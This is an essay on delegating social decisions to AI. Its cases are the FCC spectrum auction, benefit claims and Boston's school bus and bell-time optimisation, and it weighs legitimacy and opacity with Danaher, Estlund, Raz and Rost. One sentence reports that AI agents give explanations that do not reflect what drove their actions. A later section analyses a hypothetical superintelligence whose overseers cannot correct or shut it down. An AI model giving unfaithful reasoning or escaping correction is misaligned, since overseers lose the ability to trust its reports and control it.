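# Delegating social decisions to AI: what is gained, and what it costs in human autonomy and understanding

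## What is delegated and what may be lost

Public authorities, hospitals and companies now use computer systems for many choices that officials, professionals or elected bodies used to make themselves. Some of these are social decisions, meaning decisions that bind many people or share something out among them, such as setting a school timetable, awarding a welfare benefit, allocating a place on a waiting list or making a rule. To delegate a social decision is to let a system make it, or recommend an answer that people then follow by default. In public debate, the term "artificial intelligence" covers several kinds of system. Optimisation software searches for the best arrangement within stated limits, statistical models predict how a case will turn out, and large language models generate text, including draft rules and summaries of what people think.

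Delegating decisions to AI looks most attractive where human institutions keep failing. At its simplest, the choice is between leaving a problem unsolved and letting an AI system solve it in a way nobody can fully explain. The people affected may get a better outcome but have less say in it, and they may no longer understand why things happen as they do.

How good or bad that exchange is depends on the baseline, meaning the human process that the system replaces, which has its own errors, biases and secrets. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, therefore ask whether delegation improves matters "relative to what baseline, for whom". They describe the baseline favourably, writing that people's reliance on doctors or lawyers is partial, open to challenge and backed by accountability. That description may fit when a chatbot replaces a good physician,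 but it fits less well when a system replaces an overloaded office that made a family wait two years for an unexplained refusal.

### Why some problems defeat institutions

A social problem is intractable when existing institutions have repeatedly failed to solve it, sometimes because it is too complex. When the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out to move radio frequencies from television to wireless internet, the stations that stayed on the air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, who advised on the FCC's auction, count 2,993 American and Canadian stations and at least 29 channels in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (2017). With 29 channels, there are up to 29 to the power of 2,993 possible assignments, a number with more than 4,300 digits. Even checking whether a given set of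 stations fits is "NP-complete", which means that any method will take impossibly long on some inputs, under an assumption most computer scientists accept. No committee could have done this work, but software did enough of it for the auction to run.

The same auction shows a second source of failure, the breakdown of cooperation. Suppose two stations occupy a channel that is worth 10 to a wireless company and 3 to each station. A sale would benefit everyone. But once one station has agreed, the other's consent adds 7 to the value of the deal, and its owner can hold out for nearly that much. If both owners do so, they demand 14 for something worth 10, and the deal collapses. Faster computers would not have prevented this. Congress removed much of the difficulty in 2012 by giving each station a right to interference-free coverage on some channel, but not necessarily its current one. If an owner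 asked too much, the FCC could then move the station instead of buying it out, using software to find the new channel. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, the auction raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.1 billion went to broadcasters, and all trades were voluntary. That is true of the sales, but a station that kept broadcasting could not veto its new channel.

Disagreement about values is harder to resolve by computation. A transplant service may have to choose between the sickest patient and the one who would live longest with a new organ, and no calculation can determine whose claim is stronger. A system can help by showing how many lives or years each ranking would lose. But someone must first give it an objective, the quantity to maximise or minimise, and whoever picks the objective settles the dispute, perhaps without noticing. Technical convenience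 can also influence these choices. The FCC treated interference with a station as minimal if no other single station disturbed more than 0.5% of its audience. It chose this definition to keep the computation manageable, although several neighbours together could in principle disturb more. Simulations found that the total was never much larger, so the shortcut seems to have been fair, but it was still a judgement about how much loss viewers should bear.

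Finally, institutions fail because officials are corrupt or overwhelmed, as when a minister steers contracts to friends or a benefits office receives more claims than its staff can read. AI helps an overwhelmed office by processing claims faster, though it also repeats its mistakes quickly. It helps less with corruption, because software can replace a bribable official at one step, but the people who write the criteria, enter the data or carry out the result can still act corruptly.

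### From advice to decision

Delegation comes in degrees. In the weakest form, a system gives advice, which a person weighs along with everything else. In a stronger form, its recommendation becomes the default, and a person must act to depart from it. In the strongest form, the output takes effect without review. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say delegation begins when someone adopts an output in a consequential decision with little checking or comparison of alternatives; asking a system for background information need not count.

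The terms commonly used for these degrees come from the debate about military robots. A human in the loop must approve each decision, a human on the loop can override decisions, and a human out of the loop has no part in them. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher applies the terms to tax enforcement. Software might select audit targets only when an official asks it to. It might sort through data continuously and issue recommendations or even court summonses, which officials then choose whether to follow. Or it might do everything without officials. Designers can also make the degree of human involvement depend on the outcome of a decision. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but adds, "It may not reject anyone on its own." This asymmetry is sensible, although a place at the back of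 the queue can amount to a rejection if the aid runs out first.

Labels of this kind describe the formal arrangement, and practice often differs from it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed such a difference in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA supplied only a number, and a bank decided on the loan. But a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, and for that reason the court treated the score itself as the decision.

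Reviewers slide into agreement partly because they may lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes, citing earlier research, and partly because following the computer lightens their responsibility. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add "approval fatigue", the inattention that sets in after many requests for consent, and the tendency to agree with a suggestion that arrives before one has formed a view. Having people monitor the system and step in only when needed doesn't solve the problem, since they become less vigilant when little goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists some countermeasures, including having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, asking them for reasons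 whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Such audits matter because a low rate of overrides can mean either that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading.

### Two kinds of autonomy

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life by reasons and values they can endorse. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide it into competence, which includes planning, memory and self-control, and authenticity, which requires motives and values that are truly one's own. They write about professionals who use AI support, and they do not regard every loss as a harm. For example, a programmer who can no longer code well alone may produce better code with assistance. Buijsman and colleagues consider losing control over one's decisions and values much more serious. For someone subject to a social decision, such as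 a benefit claimant, autonomy depends more on whether they can foresee the decision, plan around it or refuse it.

Collective autonomy is a community's ability to set, contest and revise the rules its members live under. It can survive where personal autonomy shrinks. A town might vote, after a full debate, for a system that assigns every child to a school and leaves parents no choice. The reverse also happens. Each citizen may be content with what a system gives them while the rule behind it never comes before an elected body. Danaher is concerned with collective autonomy. He uses the term "algocracy" for governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argues that it threatens legitimacy, which gives a decision-maker the right to bind people and is distinct from being good at deciding.

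### Understanding the decision, the system and the world

A person can understand a single decision, the system that made it, or the part of the world that the system governs, and can understand one without the others. In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing as insufficient. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, states that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. That explanation might still tell her little about the system, such as what data it uses for everyone, how it weighs them, and how often it errs. Even a full account of the system might leave everybody ignorant about why people fail to pay their bills. A lender probably learns something about that from interviewing borrowers for twenty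 years, but may not from reading scores for as long.

These kinds of understanding serve different purposes. An applicant needs to know why she was refused in order to appeal. A parliament that wants to change the rule has to understand the system, at least in outline. People need knowledge of the world to notice that the system pursues the wrong aim, or to take over when it breaks down. Nobody needs all of this understanding all the time. The designers of the spectrum auction wanted bidding to be simple for hundreds of station owners, and an owner could decide sensibly whether to sell without following any of the channel computations.

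### Why different systems are hard to follow

A decision process is opaque when people cannot understand the grounds for its decisions. The grounds may be secret, too technical for a lay person, or too complex for anyone. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can often explain technical grounds to a lay person, but neither removes the complexity.

Optimisation software can be opaque even though its makers have specified everything. A small packing problem makes this visible. Given items of size z_j and bins of capacity w_i, let x_ij equal 1 if item j goes into bin i and 0 otherwise. The task is then to

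maximise Σ_i Σ_j z_j x_ij, subject to Σ_j z_j x_ij ≤ w_i for every bin i and Σ_i x_ij ≤ 1 for every item j.

The task is to pack as much as possible without overfilling any bin or using any item twice. Anyone can check that a proposed packing obeys these limits. A packing is best if no alternative beats it, but a person cannot check all the alternatives once the problem grows, and there may be no shorter way to explain why it is best. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 participants pairs of equally good solutions to puzzles with seven to nine items and asked which was easier to understand. People preferred solutions that were displayed in order, that resembled the result of a simple packing heuristic, and whose bins had simple contents. The puzzles were small, and the study recorded which solution seemed clearer but did not test whether anyone understood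 it. Still, it suggests that when several solutions tie, a designer can choose the one that is easier to understand without making the packing worse.

People can also recover some understanding afterwards. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) presents a method for a very common form of optimisation problem. A user proposes an alternative they prefer, and the method shows which constraints stop it from being better, in most cases within 60 seconds. This explains why the user's option was not chosen, which is often what an affected person wants to know. *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues, 2025) instead treats a solution as explainable if it closely resembles solutions used before in similar circumstances. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out the unfamiliar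 solutions that people turned to the software to find.

With statistical prediction, the difficulty starts earlier because a training procedure, not a person, derives the decision rule from past cases. If the rule is a short formula with a few factors, a person can read it, but it reflects past correlations and may not provide a reason that fits the individual. A neural network has a vast number of parameters that typically correspond to no quantity in the world, so users, as Buijsman and colleagues point out, often have only its outputs and accuracy scores to go on. They also get no reliable warning when a case lies outside what the network has learned to handle. Language models are neural networks that can also produce explanations on request, but Mitchell and colleagues report that AI agents built on such models can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions. A fluent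 but false explanation is harder to notice than an optimiser's lack of any explanation.

### Six questions for any delegation

Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, proposes five conditions for handing tasks to AI agents. The user authorises the delegation and can revoke it; its scope has limits; the user can reconstruct what the system did and why; the user can contest the result; and the user keeps the practical skills that supervision requires. The conditions suit a person who delegates their own affairs. Social decisions also bind people who never authorised anything, and the argument for delegating them rests on an improvement over the baseline, which the five conditions leave out. A comparison of real cases therefore needs a somewhat different list:

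1. What was the human baseline? It should be the process as it actually ran, with its delays and biases.
2. What did people gain, and how did anyone measure it? A forecast or a simulation is weaker evidence than a result observed after the change.
3. Who chose the objective? It may have been a legislature, an agency, a vendor or a research team.
4. What could the affected people understand, of their own decision, of the system and of the world it governs?
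5. Could they contest the decision and have it changed, or leave the arrangement altogether? A right of appeal counts for little if nobody has the power or the time to alter the result.
6. Could the community reverse the delegation? A law can restore the old procedure on paper, but somebody must still know how to run it.

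## Arguments for and against rule by better but opaque systems

Suppose a system decides more accurately and quickly than the office it replaced, but nobody, including its makers, can follow how it reaches its answers. Whether its decisions may bind people is a question of legitimacy, which good results may not settle. Bad results need not destroy legitimacy either. Citizens usually accept, for example, that they owe even a foolish tax if a proper parliament passed it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises opponents of automated decisions for invoking legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy, and for conflating different standards for judging power.

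### Outcomes, procedures or both

Pure instrumentalists hold that only a procedure's results can give it the right to bind people. Pure proceduralists reply that people can't know the ideal result in advance, so a procedure needs virtues of its own, such as letting those affected understand it and contribute to it. Mixed accounts require both good results and procedural virtues. Danaher prefers a mixed account because either pure view can justify too much. An instrumentalist might have to approve of cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, and a proceduralist might have to approve of a respectful hearing that predictably led to a terrible decision. He doubts that pure instrumentalists exist, and he admits that the line between outcome and procedure is blurred, since a witness's suffering can also count as an outcome.

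The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses a coin toss to test pure proceduralism, the view that democracy matters only because it gives everyone an equal chance to influence the decision. If that were right, a coin toss would do as well as a vote, since everyone would have the same zero chance of influencing the result, and it would cost less. Hardly anyone would accept government by coin toss, so people must expect voting to apply some intelligence to the problem.

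Estlund models his own mixed account on the jury trial. A proper verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but it would not if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty and free the innocent. Democratic laws likewise bind people because they come from a procedure that does better than chance, and better than any rival that people could generally accept. Estlund grants that more accurate procedures may exist. An instrumentalist would consider them more legitimate, but on Estlund's view greater accuracy gives a system no right to rule unless people could also generally accept it.

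### From knowing better to ruling

Rule by those who know better is called "epistocracy". Danaher sets out the argument for it, which Estlund formulated in order to resist it, in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and they are the standard for judging whether a public procedure is legitimate.
2. In any society, some people can tell better than others which outcomes these are.
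3. If such people exist, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people hold all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

This becomes an argument for delegation if "people" is replaced with "AI systems". It does not require a machine that is wise in general. Following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, Danaher notes that a group may know better only on a narrow range of decisions and for a limited time. Most software in public offices is similarly limited.

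A democrat could oppose rule by better systems by denying that political questions have right answers. Estlund, in *Making truth safe for democracy*, calls this strategy "exotic", since most people think that some policies really are unjust. A second defence is to deny that anyone knows better than anyone else, but *Authority and Expertise* points out that this would make it hard to understand how voters criticise politicians and choose among candidates. A third defence appeals to the good effects of political participation on people's characters. Estlund doubts that this is enough on its own, because participation probably educates people only if they have other grounds for hoping that the process will serve their aims, and a livelier citizenry would hardly make up for atrocities that another system could have prevented.

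Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that their knowledge gives them authority. He calls the inference from one to the other the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. A wish to subordinate another race disqualifies a view, but being mistaken does not. So even if the pope knew God's will, a state could not justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine.

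Claims to expertise fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. A driver can recognise a good mechanic because she knows that a car should run smoothly. In politics, people disagree about the goals themselves, so they have no agreed measure of success for identifying experts.

Estlund pressed this point in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006). He argued that reasonable citizens could doubt whether economists or graduates make better political decisions, and that the possibility of such doubt was enough to rule out giving them more votes. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected Estlund of assuming democracy in order to defend it. This suspicion has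 some force, because Estlund's argument depends heavily on which views count as qualified, and he leaves that largely open. But Caplan's answer works only once people have established who knows best, which is what they dispute.

*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan, who agrees that a nutritionist may not force a diet on anyone, however good it would be for them. He argues instead that incompetence disqualifies people from holding power over others. Applied to delegation, this argument counts against the current decision-makers if they are incompetent. A benefits office that misjudges a third of its claims, for example, has a weak case for continuing to judge them. But disqualifying the office does not justify putting software in charge, because the community could instead hire more staff or write a simpler rule.

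Software makes expertise easier to recognise in one respect. A system that has handled 50,000 cases has a longer record than any politician, and people can count its errors wherever they agree on the measure. For example, they can check whether an assignment of television channels keeps interference within the limit, just as they can check a mechanic's work. With a rule for sharing out scarce housing, people can learn from the record only how well the system served the objective that somebody chose for it, so Estlund's objection applies in full.

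### The threat of algocracy

Where Estlund worries about citizens who can't agree on who knows best, Danaher worries about citizens who can't follow the reasoning at all. He separates this problem of opacity from the more familiar complaint that authorities gather personal data covertly. A state could respect everyone's privacy and still govern by methods that nobody understands. His argument is short:

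1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses. People have traditionally stored books with books and furniture with furniture, so anyone could learn the arrangement. Under Amazon's "chaotic storage", software tags each incoming item with a barcode and sends it to any shelf with room. The method reportedly wastes less and turns stock over faster. Workers know the purpose of the arrangement and may approve of it, but because unrelated products sit side by side, they can fill an order only by following a route the software plots.

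Danaher fears that public institutions will reach the same point gradually, adopting each system for good reasons and starting with ones that are easy to understand. The warehouse is better evidence of dependence than of illegitimacy, since a worker needs only to find the goods, while a citizen may want to know why the state is investigating her. Danaher recognizes this difference. He argues that taxpayers must not only know that software picks out likely evaders but also be able to examine the factors it relies on, though not every detail of the computation.

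In principle, designers could build systems that meet this standard, but Danaher sees three obstacles. Machine-learned rules are difficult to interpret. Companies guard trade secrets, and agencies fear that people will game a published method. New programs are also built on older ones, so their results depend on interactions that would take a very long time to trace. One might object that the real rulers are the programmers, who do understand the systems. Danaher replies that programmers may not understand them, and that rule by programmers would only be another form of epistocracy.

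Danaher nevertheless hesitates to recommend that people block or dismantle such systems. The technologies are already everywhere, often unnoticed, and resisting them would have moral drawbacks. Understaffed revenue agencies miss tax evasion that software could detect, and public services lose the money. Resistance might also make decisions less fair. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities by limiting the discretion that lets officials' biases affect decisions. He also suggests that privileged majorities dislike automated profiling because they can no longer count on a human official to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this, since bias can enter when programmers translate a policy into code, but he thinks that careful design might reduce it.

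### Attempts to keep people involved

If authorities keep the systems, they could try to restore participation in other ways. Danaher examines four and finds each insufficient by itself.

Human review is the most familiar safeguard. A 1995 European directive gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Other proposals would add notice, a hearing and an impartial adjudicator. Danaher objects that a reviewer can do little with a system that no one can interpret. If experts can interpret it, courts and citizens will depend on those experts, which brings back epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Whether reviewers catch errors in practice is a separate empirical question.

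He next considers drugs or implants that improve human memory and reasoning, an idea he had defended in earlier work. These might narrow the gap between ordinary citizens and experts, but they wouldn't help anyone follow a system that draws on billions of data points. "Sousveillance", in which citizens record the authorities, fails because a recording can prove that an official lied but can't explain how a system reached a score.

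The last proposal is to give everyone an algorithmic partner that interprets the other systems for them. Danaher notes that large organisations hold the most useful data, and that most people would have to rely on somebody else to build the partner. He also cites chess, where strong players could be a liability in human-computer teams because they second-guessed the machine too often. To succeed, they had to defer to the computer, which is the habit the partner was supposed to prevent. Using a calculator gives nobody a conscious grasp of the steps it performs, even if, as some philosophers hold, tools such as notebooks and calculators can become part of a person's mind. Merging human brains with the systems might provide that grasp, but this is speculative, and it might dissolve the individual whose say in decisions it was meant to protect.

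Danaher's best hope is that the law would permit only systems that experts can understand, and enhancement would then free the public from dependence on those experts. This may demand more than his argument needs, because once the law has excluded the systems that nobody understands, rival experts, independent auditors and journalists can reduce the dependence without anyone altering their brain. Citizens still won't fully understand the systems, but they can compare accounts and decide whom to trust. Language models, which are partners of a kind, have also become common since he wrote, though people still depend on the companies that build them.

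### The case for deferring

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an account of authority that suits delegation better. According to his normal justification thesis, someone has authority over a person who would conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this requires people only to assess the authority's track record, not to understand its reasoning, so an opaque system could qualify.

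Suppose software decides when residents of a river town must evacuate. The residents already have reasons to leave if the water will reach them and to stay if it won't. They judge correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the software does so in 90, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases, and the software will be right in 27 of these. A resident who overrules the software whenever they disagree will be right in only 70 cases. This is why Raz thinks a legitimate directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than be added to it. If a resident knows something the software doesn't, such as that a bridge has collapsed, the assumption of independent errors no longer holds and overruling may be wise.

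The example also shows limits of the thesis. Floods are rare, so the track record may be limited. A farmer with a herd to move has different reasons from a tenant with a suitcase, and for Raz an authority can be legitimate for one person but not another. Someone must also decide how many false alarms to accept for one timely escape, and accuracy alone can't justify that choice of objective.

Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Evacuation tonight seems to be such a matter, since most people care more about surviving than about making the decision themselves. Suppose the same software orders the town to move permanently because expected flood damage exceeds the value of the houses. It may correctly predict that in twenty years most residents would be happier elsewhere. The normal justification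 thesis might still be satisfied, but people have strong reason to decide for themselves where to live and what to risk for a place they love. The software could therefore have authority to order the evacuation but not the move. Raz gives no formula for harder cases, such as a ban on new building by the river. His condition also concerns individuals deciding for themselves, so extending it to a community requires a further argument.

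The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr offer a more practical defence of delegation, arguing that existing American administrative law can accommodate much use of machine learning by federal agencies. Congress may delegate power to an agency if it gives the agency an intelligible principle to follow, and officials who use an algorithm must state its objective with unusual precision. Due process requires courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on government, and an accurate system may do well on that test. An agency can give reasons by explaining what the system is for, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests, without describing every computation. Coglianese and Lehr assume that officials still control the objective and check the results. They show that American law can permit such systems, but not that citizens have reason to accept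 them.

*Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* predicts that government in Britain will keep using algorithms because they are cheap and public finances are under pressure, even after the controversy over the algorithm that generated A-level grades, the school-leaving results on which university places depend. It therefore considers how public law can secure the advantages of algorithms while limiting the risks.

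Defenders of delegation also accuse their opponents of demanding more transparency from software than from people. Nobody can inspect a caseworker's brain, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations that she sincerely believes. Jurors in English and American criminal trials usually give no reasons, yet Estlund uses the jury as his model of a binding procedure. Software is in some ways easier to examine. An investigator can submit the same application twice with only the applicant's age changed, which is hardly possible with a caseworker who remembers the first one.

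Anyone who demands a complete account of a machine's inner workings but asks for nothing comparable from people applies a double standard. That doesn't mean the two should be treated identically. A claimant can ask a caseworker what she meant, and a court can hold her responsible. One official's prejudice affects only some cases, whereas an error in a shared model can affect all of them. These differences justify asking for records, tests and a responsible person, none of which requires a transparent model. Danaher's argument survives in a weaker form, because he already regards deference to human experts as a compromise. If ordinary bureaucracy also fails his standard, that may be a reason to reform it.

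### What people need explanations for

Neither side has yet said exactly why opacity is wrong. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opaque government loses legitimacy because opacity leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public, not because it is wrong in itself. Algorithmic decision-makers, unlike human rulers, do not seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards used to judge human government apply with less force to algorithms, and that critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

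The first half of this objection improves Danaher's argument by focusing it on what people lose when they can't understand a decision. The second half matters less for present forms of delegation, because a ministry that installs a system still owes claimants a fair hearing, even though the software has no such duty. Volkov's difficulty would become serious if no human institution were responsible for the system.

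The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. People lose this ability under opaque systems. Someone applying for housing benefit needs to know the rules beforehand in order to plan, and the grounds for a refusal afterwards in order to spot a mistake. If the agency tells her that her income in March was too high, she can show that it included a one-off payment, but if it tells her only that her score was 0.43, she can't tell what to challenge. This argument holds humans and AI to the same standard, because an office that applies unpublished rules by hand fails her just as badly.

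Self-advocacy concerns the individual claimant, but the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham also connect autonomy with the legitimacy of the state as a whole. When police act on algorithmic predictions, the state uses its power to harm people and owes them a justification. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target voters, raised a second problem. Elections give a government grounds to rule only under certain conditions, and manipulating how citizens form their views may undermine those conditions. This problem affects delegation even where every claimant receives a good explanation, because a vote to adopt a system gives it little authority if the voters had false beliefs about what it would do.

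Explanations must also meet some standard, since otherwise any explanation would be enough. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* offers a partial answer, based on the idea that political power must be justified by reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. It applies this idea to an algorithm's standards of evidence as well as its values. For example, a lender might prove that people from a certain street default more often, and an applicant could accept the statistics but reasonably reject the use of her address against her.

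### Useful in practice or valuable in itself

People may value autonomy and understanding for what they achieve. Claimants who understand a decision, for example, can find errors in it. Suppose an intelligible rule gets 12 cases in 100 wrong and an opaque system gets 10 wrong. Appeals correct three of the rule's errors but none of the opaque system's, because the people it wrongs can't tell what to appeal against. The rule then ends with nine errors and the opaque system with 10, so comparing them before appeals would favor the wrong one.

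Human involvement can also limit power. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes human institutions as places where officials with different judgements and incentives "fight things out", and argues that a liberal state depends on officials being able to resist from within. A president who wants to deny benefits to his opponents needs many clerks, some of whom may refuse or talk to the press, but with an automated system he may need only a few engineers. However, conflict among officials also blocks good policies, which is one reason institutions have failed to solve some problems for so long.

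Anyone who defends human understanding of decisions as a way to find errors and stop abuses has to show that real people, with the time and knowledge they have, do this often enough to outweigh the better decisions an opaque system would make. They must also show that audits, courts or divided control over the software wouldn't work as well. The answer can differ from one agency to the next, and it can change as systems improve.

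Anyone who claims that human autonomy and understanding are valuable in themselves has to show that something is missing without them, even when the system makes no errors and nobody can abuse it. If such a system set a town's budget and left everyone better off, but nobody had a say or knew why the money went where it did, many people would feel that the residents had become wards of the system. Perhaps the residents would have lost their equal standing as people who govern themselves. But the feeling might come from a suspicion, carried over from real life, that the system will eventually fail or fall into the wrong hands, so the claim needs a reason that doesn't depend on that suspicion.

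Those who defend human decision-making must also say how much the loss of autonomy and understanding matters. Few people would keep a human procedure they could understand if it let hundreds more people die each year, though many might keep one that made traffic slightly slower. The people harmed by worse decisions are often not the ones who most enjoy taking part in making them. Defenders must also explain why people hand themselves over to surgeons and pilots without feeling diminished. This is probably because they choose to do so, for a limited purpose, and can choose differently next time. That reasoning would allow a community to delegate many decisions, provided it could take them back.

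### When the ruler far exceeds the ruled

Taking power back may become difficult if the system has much greater abilities than the people who supervise it. Rost considers a future artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human institution, with binding authority over a limited field. He argues that theories of government tacitly assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that the governors and the governed have roughly equal understanding. Citizens must be able to follow a public justification, judge whether an interference is arbitrary, or assess an authority's record. A central bank knows more than the parliament that created it, but parliament can still monitor its performance and change its mandate. A superintelligence, however, might understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

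Rost evaluates such an arrangement on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. He finds structural failures in four. Better institutional design might fix two of them, scope limits and resilience, but he thinks the other two require new theory in political philosophy. One is the problem of giving public reasons that nobody can comprehend. The other is domination. On the republican view he adopts, a ruler dominates people by having an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if the ruler is benevolent and never uses it.

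He also finds that the safeguards weaken together. In ordinary government, a court may catch what an auditor misses. But when a system is far more capable than the people overseeing it, courts and auditors both rely on the same human capacity to understand what it is doing, and both fail when that capacity does. More overseers of the same kind would then add little protection.

These conclusions come from conceptual analysis of a hypothetical ruler, not from observation. Rost treats failure on any one of the six dimensions as enough to reject a proposal, while conceding that existing independent bodies do not satisfy all six perfectly. A defender of delegation could fairly object to a double standard here as well. Rost's analysis also supports delegation in some cases, because the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to handle them favours moving a problem upwards when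 existing institutions demonstrably can't solve it. But a system better than people at everything would give them a reason to hand over the next problem too. Rost therefore requires that identifiable human institutions keep the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement, and that they be able to use this authority with the abilities they already have.

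## School start times in Boston and San Francisco

Setting a city's school start times is intractable in two of the ways described earlier, because the computation is too large for planners and families disagree about what the times should be. Many American districts stagger these "bell times" so that one bus can serve several schools in turn, and Boston relies on this heavily. *A Bounded Formulation for The School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018) reports that Boston's bus system has around 3,000 routes and more than 650 buses, and costs $120 million a year.

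### Why moving one bell moves others

Imagine a district with a high school and two elementary schools, Elm and Fir. It owns two buses, each able to carry all of one school's riders, and schools may open at 7:30 or 8:30. The high school now opens at 7:30 and the elementary schools at 8:30. The first bus drops off the high school's students and delivers Elm's pupils to school 55 minutes later, while the second bus serves Fir.

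The district then moves the high school's start to 8:30 so that teenagers can sleep longer. All three schools now open at the same time, which would take three buses. To manage with two, one bus must drop pupils at an elementary school at 7:30 and then bring in a second school's pupils by 8:30. A bus leaving Elm can complete the high school's run in 50 minutes. A bus leaving Fir, which is across town, needs 75 minutes for the high school's run and 80 for Elm's, so it would be late to either. Elm must therefore open an hour earlier, although nobody had complained about its start time. If the high school could open at 8:45, Fir could move to 7:30 instead and Elm could keep its current time. The bus times limit which timetables are possible, but someone still has to decide whose mornings will change.

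Three schools with two possible start times each have only eight possible timetables, which a planner can check by hand. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) points out that ten schools with three possible times each have 59,049. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* reports that Boston officials spoke of "1.8 octodecillion" arrangements. That is 1.8 × 10^57, the number that 120 schools with three possible times each would have.

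### The Boston competition

Boston's existing timetable was a poor baseline. A 1990 policy put schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, which were supposed to swap times every five years. The district never enforced the rotation, and most schools kept their 1990 times. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin found in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019) that over 74% of high school students started before 8:00, despite medical evidence that early starts harm teenagers. Elementary schools started later in wealthier neighbourhoods, and economically disadvantaged high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. Because staff drew bus routes by hand, the district could hardly estimate the cost of any other timetable.

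In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a national competition for a better method. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. Their routing software assigns pupils to stops within walking distance and links the stops into trips. For each school it keeps several possible sets of trips, some using fewer buses and others giving shorter rides. It then chooses a set for each school, considering all the schools together, so that buses can pass easily from one school to the next. The best routes for one school may fit badly with other schools' routes, and in the team's experiments, keeping two sets per school improved the results by 20%.

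The software's routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the manual routes. To smooth the transition, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first year, which *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports as a 7% reduction. Bertsimas and colleagues put the saving at almost $5 million and report that the average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

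The team then turned to the bell times. If t_S is the opening time of school S, their model looks for the times that

minimise Σ_S c(S, t_S) + Σ_S,S′ c(S, t_S, S′, t_S′).

The first sum adds up penalties for each school's own start time, such as a high school opening at 7:30. The second adds up penalties for pairs of schools, mainly for how badly their bus trips fit together at the chosen times. The district weights the penalties to reflect its priorities. The software picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while all the others stay fixed, and repeats this until it finds no more improvements. The result may not be the best possible timetable. But if the software has checked every group of n schools without finding an improvement, any better timetable must change at least n + 1 of them. A parent could learn that moving her school alone would not improve the total, but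 not whether the total included everything that mattered to her.

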